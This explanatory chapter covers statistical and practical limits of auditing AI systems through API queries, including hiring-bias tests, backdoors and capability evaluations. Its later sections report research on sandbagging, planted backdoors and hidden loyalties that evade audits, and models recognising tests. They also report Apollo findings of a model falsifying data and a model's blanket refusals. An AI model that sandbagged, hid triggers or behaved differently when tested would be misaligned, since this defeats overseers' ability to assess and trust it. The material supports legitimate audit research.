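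Decisions can also vary. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models run the same data analysis ten times in each configuration and found that an analyst can't assume the same results even at temperature 0. The problem is worse for models that reason before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in early tokens can send the reasoning down different paths and change the accuracy of the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list reasoning as always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so an auditor of those models can't avoid the problem by turning reasoning off.

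### More CVs or more repeats?

Random variation doesn't prevent an auditor from measuring a rate, but she has to decide how to spend her queries. Suppose she sends K different CVs m times each and averages the results. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the mean = between-prompt variance / K + within-prompt variance / (K × m)

Between-prompt variance measures how much the chance of rejection differs from one CV to another, and within-prompt variance measures how much the verdict on the same CV changes between tries. Both contribute to the variance of the mean rejection rate. The square root of that variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean.

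Say the assistant rejects 20% of CVs, with a between-prompt variance of 0.04 and a within-prompt variance of 0.12.

| Different CVs | Times each | Total queries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 0.9 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.8 points |

Repeating queries reduces only the part of the error that comes from different answers to the same prompt, so 25,000 queries on 500 CVs give a less precise rate than 2,500 CVs sent once each. If a new CV costs no more than a repeat, the auditor should choose the new CV. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a statistical model in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365.

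Repeats are worth buying when new prompts are expensive. The most efficient number is

m = √((within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a query))

If paying a recruiter to write and check each CV costs $1.20, and each query costs $0.10, the best number of times to send each CV, m, is √(3 × 12), or 6. A budget of $900 then covers 500 CVs sent six times each, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If each CV were sent only once, the same budget would cover 692 CVs, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

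The auditor also needs repeats to draw any conclusion about a particular applicant. With a within-prompt variance of 0.12, two submissions of the same CV would get different reject decisions 24% of the time (twice the variance). An employer might find this inconsistency more troubling than the overall rejection rate, and an audit that sent each CV once could not detect it.

Replies to repeats of one CV are related, just as replies to variations of it are. If the auditor treats 2,500 replies to 500 CVs as independent, she gets a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.1. Miller recommends averaging the replies to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

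### Miller's argument against temperature 0

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the within-prompt variance, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong where it was below. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The total variance with one reply per question is therefore 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 the auditor can't reduce it by repeating questions.

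In the other example, the chance of a correct answer ranges from one-third to 100% across the questions. The average score at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature 0, the same model scores 75%, 8 points higher, because three-quarters of the questions had a chance above half.

The distortion can be worse for rare failures. The CV in the first section had a 9% chance of rejection at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0. If the recruitment firm runs its assistant at temperature 1, an audit of the underlying model at temperature 0 could report no rejections for a thousand CVs like that one, while employers would see about 90.

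Researchers don't agree on a standard temperature. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used the default of 1.0 to reflect typical use. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history knowledge, used 0 for Claude models and 1 for Gemini, because lower values reportedly make Gemini's answers worse. It used the default of 1 for GPT-5 models, whose temperature could not be changed. Some of the gaps between models in such a comparison could come from the different temperatures.

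Like GPT-6 Astra, the newer models Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 do not accept a custom temperature. Where customers can still set the temperature, changing it may affect more than randomness. Anthropic says that text from Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, but that replies to requests with a non-default temperature might not. It is safer to keep the settings that users get and pay for enough queries to average out the variation.

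A measure can be stable even when single replies vary. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measures how many identical items a model can count before it usually gets the total wrong. For nine models with no temperature control, Dai and Fan repeated the test five times around the point of failure. The standard deviation of the results was between 0.7% and 6% of the count.

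### Records that let others check the result

Someone who repeats an audit should expect a similar rate, but not identical replies. Suppose a second auditor draws 500 new CVs from the same script and sends each five times. If nothing has changed, the two rates will be within 3.1 points of each other 95% of the time. If the second auditor reuses the original 500 CVs, variance between prompts no longer affects the comparison, and the margin shrinks to 1.9 points. The first auditor therefore helps most by sharing the exact CVs, in private if she fears that the provider will tune its system to them. A later section discusses whether a larger gap means that the endpoint has changed.

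Published research often falls short of this. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers from 2024. Of the 18 that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) is a good example of careful record-keeping. Its main log has 4,310 entries, including 4 failed calls and 16 duplicates of successful ones. The paper states a rule for handling these, which is to keep the last successful reply, and this leaves the 4,290 results that the plan called for. The rule matters because every retry is another random draw, so an auditor who chose among duplicates after reading them could bias the results.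 In a second run, one of 2,490 results was missing, and the paper counted it as a failure.

For the hiring assistant, the auditor would need to keep the following:

| Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Endpoint address, model name requested and returned, and any service in between | Two audits may compare different systems |
| Date, time and time zone of every query | Nobody can match the results to a later announcement of a change |
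| Full text and settings of every request, including settings left at their defaults | A rerun may use a different temperature or length limit |
| Every raw reply, with its metadata | Others can't regrade the replies or see which ones a filter blocked |
| Number of repeats, failed and duplicate calls, and the retry rule | Others can't tell whether she picked the replies that suited her |
| Script and random seed that produced the CVs | Others can't draw new CVs from the same population |
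| Grading rule, and any judge's model name, prompt and verdicts | A different judge may explain a different rate |

An exact rerun may be impossible even with complete records. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, and ordinary requests to them now return an error, though researchers can apply for continued access. Once a model is gone, the saved replies may be the only evidence. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline. If the auditor also sends her CVs to a model with downloadable weights and keeps a copy of the weights, others can later rerun that part of the audit and check her prompts, code and grading without the provider's help.

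## Can queries alone show that a system is biased?

An auditor tests for bias by comparing how a system treats two groups. She can do this through an API in two ways, which can produce different results for the same system.

In a paired design, an auditor writes a résumé, copies it and changes only a group marker, a detail such as a name that signals the applicant's group, then compares the system's two verdicts. The method comes from labor economics. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

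In a group comparison, an auditor collects different CVs for each group and compares the share that gets an interview. Gender Shades, the best-known API audit, compared groups in this way. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and counted how often each service got the person's gender wrong. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. Both audits could measure error rates because the researchers had a correct answer for every photograph. An auditor with made-up CVs can't do this, because nobody knows which invented applicant would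 do the job well.

Suppose the hiring assistant ignores graduation year but recommends an interview for 60% of applicants with a recent certificate and 30% of those without one. If 70% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones have a certificate, the assistant recommends 51% of the younger group and 42% of the older. A group comparison finds this gap of 9 points, but a paired test finds no gap because both CVs in each pair list the same certificates. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether the certificate matters for the job, which neither method can determine.

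### The gap and the ratio

Auditors usually summarize a disparity with one of two numbers:

demographic parity gap = |interview rate of group A − interview rate of group B|

selection-rate ratio = interview rate of a group / interview rate of the most selected group

US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact. The two measures can rank the same disparities in opposite orders:

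| Younger applicants | Older applicants | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50% | 3 points | 0.94 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 0.83 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.50 |

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 98% of younger applicants and 96% of older ones get through, the ratio of older to younger is 0.98. If the auditor counts rejections instead, the ratio is 2, because the assistant turns away 4% of older applicants and 2% of younger ones. The gap is two percentage points either way, but it doesn't show whether the outcome is rare or common. If it is given as an absolute value, it also doesn't show which group does worse, so the auditor should report both rates with it.

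Neither measure accounts for qualifications, and both are averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested, gave different decisions to the two versions of the same profile in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of those pairs favored the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one, a gap of only 3 percentage points across all pairs.

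In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulation where another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. Nghiem and colleagues warn that ordinary fairness audits might miss this.

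Measuring only one outcome can also mislead auditors. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. An auditor who checked only hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favored women.

### How many CVs does it take?

Say the assistant really does recommend 53% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones. The auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that her test detects a gap of that size. With separate CVs for each group, she needs

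n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. That works out as 7.85 × 0.499 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 independent queries per group and 8,700 in total. A gap half as large would take four times as many.

Most of those queries go toward averaging out differences between CVs that have nothing to do with age. One applicant has twenty years of experience in nursing and another has just left college. In a pair, both versions have the same experience, so these differences cancel. Only the discordant pairs, in which the two versions get different verdicts, carry information about the gap. If D is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly

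n = 7.85 × (D − gap²) / gap²

For a gap of 3 points:

| Share of discordant pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4,400 |
| 24% | 2,100 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5.8% | 500 |

At 50%, the two verdicts in a pair are unrelated and pairing has no benefit. The 5.8% is the share that Gao and colleagues observed for GPT-3.5-turbo at temperature 0. The 24% is how often the hiring assistant in the previous section's example gave different decisions on whether to reject the same CV, so random variation alone can remove much of the benefit of pairing. Averaging several replies to each version restores some of that benefit. The auditor can also send some CVs twice unchanged to estimate how many pairs disagree by chance.

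Suppose she sends 900 pairs and 90 are discordant. In 58 of them the assistant prefers the CV with the later graduation date, and in 32 the earlier one. The gap is 26/900, or 2.9 points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. The result is 25²/90, or 6.9, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84. If she had ignored the pairing and treated the replies as two separate groups of 900, her margin of error would have been 4.6 points and she would have found no significant difference.

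The test assumes the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they also checked their results by resampling whole postings. The auditor should randomize the order of the two versions and send them close together. Otherwise, an update to the system during the audit could look like age bias.

More queries often help more than deeper access when the aim is to estimate a gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals.

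### Two large audits from 2026

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models real postings for entry-level US jobs, each with an invented candidate profile. They prompted each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in first and last name. The researchers sent all the queries through commercial APIs, including OpenRouter's, at temperature 0.

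GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model tested, returned a yes for white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding names, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

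Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. The evidence that newer models seldom favor white-sounding names is strong for this prompt, but the claim about the earlier generation is based on one model, which may not have been typical of 2023.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set out to check a result from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which had asked models to allocate charitable aid. The models favored minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalized some minority applicants when ranking appeals side by side. If that pattern were general, the format of the question might explain why earlier audits contradict each other.

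Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, most of them about hiring, lending and emergency triage. For each field, they took 12 profiles and put 40 names on each. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. They fixed their main test before collecting any data. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, Black-sounding names were rated 0.047 points higher than white-sounding ones, about half the 0.090-point gap in *FairFund-Bench*. The models said yes to 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

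To find out how much bias such a test could have missed, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They clearly recovered disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 standard deviations but could not tell those of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, which is about the size of the disputed effects. After adding more hiring rankings, they could rule out a hiring penalty for Black-sounding names as large as the biggest ranking penalty in *FairFund-Bench*, but they could not rule out one that large for lending or triage. They also reran the original aid requests and got effects in the same directions as before, but the intervals included zero. So the original finding may be specific to its materials or due to chance.

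Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favored Black-sounding names by 1.04 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in its ratings. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the audits used different CVs, names, prompts and outcomes. An employer who wants to know whether the model is biased in that employer's hiring would need a third audit, with the employer's own job advertisements and settings.

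### Does the marker mean what the auditor thinks?

Besides signaling race, a name may suggest that someone grew up poor, so a model that reacts to the name may be reacting to class. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they used carry such associations and that their design can't separate the effects of race and class.

An auditor can partly separate the effects of race and class by choosing names that people have rated for perceived race and class, and matching the groups on class. She can also vary class independently, for example by giving half the applicants in each racial group a private school and a sailing club, and the other half a state school and a football team. If the racial gap is the same in both halves, class is a less likely explanation. Using many names makes it less likely that one odd name drives the result. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 names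 in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

Names are also only one way to signal a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues' effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped, and the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. An auditor who tests only names should therefore limit the finding to names. To support a broader claim about race, the auditor needs consistent results from several cues, such as names, explicit statements and membership of a student society.

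Age is even harder to isolate, because changing only a graduation year from 2015 to 1985 leaves the older applicant with thirty unexplained years. Filling them with jobs gives that applicant thirty more years of experience, so the CVs no longer differ only in age. The auditor could instead leave out the graduation year and state a date of birth, or give both applicants the same recent degree and vary only an early job. Each version has a different flaw, so agreement among them is more convincing than any one result.

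### Does the result depend on the wording?

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the language of a job advertisement strongly affected measured bias. Models favored non-white candidates over white ones when the advertisement used inclusive language, but favored white candidates when it used language about cultural fit. An audit that used only one kind of advertisement could have reported bias in either direction, depending on which kind it used.

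Rewording the instructions seems to matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases in hiring, and one appeared to lower the ratings of Black-sounding names by about a third of a standard deviation. But their schedule had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications, and when they compared similar applications, the effect shrank to almost nothing. They did find that the candidate listed first in a ranking gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or gender.

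The auditor can take a sample of real job advertisements, send every pair of CVs with several of them, rotate the order of candidates and report how much the gap varies. She can't vary the hiring assistant's instructions, because the recruitment firm writes them, but real applicants face the same instructions.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models gave tied ranks to every set of applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name. The models also gave ties when only a hobby or a neighborhood differed, so the ties are weak evidence of how they treat race. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually described a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of different quality and balance them across groups to get a usable ranking. This makes an audit harder for the model to recognize. A later section covers the separate problem of a company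 that deliberately falsifies its answers.

### What does a disparity prove?

If the auditor compares groups of CVs and finds a gap larger than chance would explain, she has established a disparity on those CVs. If she finds such a gap between paired queries that differ only in the marker, she can also say that the marker changed the endpoint's output.

Query results can show how a model behaves without showing why. Gao and colleagues suggest that later stages of training, which companies use to shape how a model behaves, moved newer models away from favoring white-sounding names. Their results fit that explanation, but the newer models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in size, training text and design. Testing the explanation would require comparing versions of one model before and after that training.

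Outputs also do not reveal intent. A manager at the recruitment firm might have written "prefer recent qualifications" to keep older people out, or because software skills go out of date quickly. The assistant would return the same verdicts in both cases, and an auditor could tell them apart only by seeing the firm's records. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Plaintiffs in such a lawsuit can seek internal records that an API customer never sees.

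The effect on real hiring may also be larger or smaller than the gap in the audit. Suppose the assistant gives scores instead of verdicts, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Younger applicants average 60 and older ones 58. An employer who interviews everyone above 40 would select 97.7% of the younger group and 96.4% of the older, a ratio of 0.99. An employer who interviews only those above 80 would select 2.3% and 1.4%, a ratio of 0.61. Only the second ratio fails the four-fifths test, although both employers use the same model.

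The assistant's recommendation goes to recruiters, who may ignore it, correct it, or trust it more when it matches their own judgment. Real applicants also differ in more than the marker, as the certificate example showed. An auditor with an API can measure what the assistant recommends, but she needs the employer's records to find out who got an interview.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on those records. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If the tool selects or classifies candidates, the auditor must divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, she instead uses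 the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. She must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and state how many people she left out because their group was unknown.

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. These rates, 48% and 47%, give a ratio of 0.979. Other groups in the example are much smaller. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals, but an auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data if she explains why.

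The audit must normally use historical data from employers' use of the tool. An employer can rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the published summary must then explain how the auditor obtained the test data. An auditor could therefore send made-up CVs through an API to audit a new tool, but not if the employer already has enough historical data.

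Historical data shows how the tool treated real applicants, which an API auditor can't determine. But the required ratios don't show whether a name or any other marker caused a difference, so a paired test is still useful. The calculation also leaves out age, so the hiring assistant could have a compliant audit with excellent ratios and still mark down everyone over 50. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

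The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but New York's formula is written into the city's own rule.

Enforcement there has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). That may be changing. The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

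## Can an auditor conclude that a fault or a dangerous ability is absent?

A gap between two age groups shows up across thousands of replies, but some faults appear only with particular inputs. Suppose the hiring assistant always rejects people who once worked for a certain rival of the recruitment firm but treats everyone else normally. How many CVs would the auditor have to send to rule out such a fault?

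If a fraction f of inputs trigger the fault, a random query misses it with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent queries hit it at least once is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one CV in a million names the rival, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of triggering the fault at least once with 100,000 random CVs. For a 95% chance, she needs about three million, which is the rule of three in reverse. Even if she triggers it, she might not notice, because the assistant also rejects many people for ordinary reasons. She would have to trigger the fault several times and spot what those CVs had in common.

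The fraction f also depends on her script. If the script never writes the rival's name, f is zero for her test and no number of queries will reveal the fault.

### Searching where faults are likely

An auditor who suspects a particular fault can look for it far more effectively than by random search. If she suspects that a CV-screening system rejects former staff of a rival firm, she could list fifty rivals, write a pair of CVs for each that differ only in the former employer, and send each CV 20 times. Those 2,000 queries would reveal a blanket rejection of former staff from any firm on her list, but they wouldn't test for rules she hadn't thought of.

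A program can also use each reply to choose the next query, but this helps only if the replies show when a query is getting closer to the one that triggers the fault. The CV template with twenty yes-or-no details has 1,048,576 versions, and in this example exactly one triggers the fault. If the assistant returned a score that rose a little with each correct detail, the auditor could change one detail at a time and reach the trigger in about twenty queries. If the reply changes only when all twenty details are right, each wrong guess rules out only one version, and she would need about 524,000 queries on average. Until she finds the fault, she can't tell which case she is in, or whether there is a fault at all.

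The auditor can get a guarantee by assuming, for example, that the fault depends on at most three of the twenty details in a CV. A set of 100 random CVs has a better than 98% chance of including every possible combination of three details. But the replies can't confirm the assumption, and the test could miss a fault that depends on four details.

### The stroke-model audit

To measure how well a search finds faults, someone has to know where the faults are. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted the faults. They trained eight models, ranging from logistic regression (a standard statistical method) to neural networks, on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each model uses 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy on joining the trial, to predict how the patient will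 fare after six months.

Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and put one flaw in each copy. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the rest added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. The models output log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a bad outcome to the chance of a good one. The subgroup flaws lowered this number by 1.0, which would turn a 20% risk into about 8%.

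The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could send invented patients to a model and read back the log-odds but couldn't see the weights. It audited each of the 32 models three times. The prompt asked for a list of problems without mentioning that anyone had planted flaws. A program scored the replies by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to 24 independent tests, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses were on one model, where the flaw reversed a fairly weak risk factor. Repeating the audit didn't help there because each run had the same weakness.

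Astra also reported many other problems. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the preset check, against the 10% that Liu and Yang had expected. They went back to the models to find out why:

| Outcome of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present in the model, but smaller than the check's threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
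| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. Still, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and it averaged more problems per run on clean models (17.3) than on flawed ones (10.0). The length of the list therefore did not show whether a model had a planted flaw. The order was more useful, because Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found the flaw.

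Access to the weights added almost nothing in Liu and Yang's one comparison. They asked Astra to write a simpler formula that imitates each model. For two clean neural networks, the formula explained 95.1% of the variation in the model's predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it had only queries. Liu and Yang didn't give Astra the weights of any flawed copy, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

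### Why the search worked, and where it wouldn't

The stroke models were easy to search because they had only 25 inputs, all with known ranges, and the flawed subgroups contained between 6% and 13% of patients. By the formula above, a random sample of 100 patients would miss a 6% subgroup only 0.2% of the time. The models also returned exact numbers, so a small change in one input visibly changed the output. The hiring assistant returns only one of three words. If some detail raised an applicant's chance of rejection from 9% to 20%, most single replies would be the same as before.

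Astra's prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it did ask about subgroups, wrong directions and sudden steps, which were the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang had planted. They also wrote a short script that checked for these three kinds using a list of established risk factors, and it found all 24. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how well an auditor finds a kind of flaw that nobody has described.

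Few of these advantages apply to a language model. Its input can be any text, and a fault might depend on a phrase, a language, the date or something the user wrote ten messages earlier. Its replies vary at random, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it can go wrong. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that query-only audits missed a narrowly triggered hidden loyalty in language models when the auditors didn't know whom it favored, and mostly missed it even when they did.

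### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

More ingenious tests would not help an auditor find some backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants on purpose and can set off with a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows this by assuming that secure digital signatures exist and that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing power, too little to break them. Phones use such signatures to check that an update comes from its maker. Cryptographers rely on them, although nobody has proved that any scheme is unbreakable.

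Under those assumptions, they proved that any classifier has a backdoored version that an auditor can't tell apart from the original by sending queries, because her chance of finding even one input on which the two give different answers is negligible, however cleverly she searches. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can change the backdoored version's verdict on any input by altering the input slightly. For some simple ways of training a model, and under a stronger cryptographic assumption, they proved that even full access to the weights and training data wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

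If the theorem's assumptions hold, no practical test based on queries can certify every model as free of backdoors. This is not evidence that any particular company has planted such a backdoor. A careless line in the recruitment firm's system prompt is much easier to find than a planted backdoor, because nobody tried to hide it.

### Testing for a dangerous ability

Auditors also want to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, provided the answer hadn't leaked and a lucky guess couldn't have produced it. If the model fails, the auditor knows only that her elicitation (her attempt to get the model's best performance) failed.

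The wording of an auditor's question can by itself hide an ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the records from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. An auditor who asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognize them. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of the best set for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08 AUROC. AUROC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

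With tools to run code, a model can check its work and correct mistakes. Without a command line, it can describe a network attack but can't carry one out or learn from error messages. An auditor who sets a low token limit may also stop the model before it finishes a long attempt.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of that limit on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared scores at the usual budget for each benchmark with scores at a larger one:

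| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right, which could overstate the help to a user who can't recognize a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they weren't. In some fields an attacker can get that feedback, for example by running an exploit to see whether it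 works.

Token budgets have an especially large effect on hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An auditor who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's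 ability.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model fell from second place to 94th on the science test described earlier. An auditor can infer almost nothing from that rank about what the model could do if someone bypassed the filter.

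Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompts don't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that performed below their real level on some tests. Prompting didn't reliably restore their full performance, but training each model on a single correct demonstration of the task restored it every time. An API-only auditor can't do this training, but an attacker who obtained the weights could.

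### Does the model recognize the test?

Auditors who use elicitation assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 AUROC, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. These scores don't show how often the models recognize a test without being asked, or whether recognizing one changes their behavior.

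Models sometimes mention, unprompted, in their written reasoning that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an independent testing group that looked for deception and sabotage. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it could reason for as long as possible. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often expressed this awareness and because Apollo had only three days for testing. An API auditor who can't see the reasoning has even less evidence for judging alignment.

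A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily models complied with requests in different contexts and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness expressed in a model's reasoning had a limited effect on its behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

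Other experiments found larger effects. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. If that holds for the audited system, the auditor's test will make it look safer than it is.

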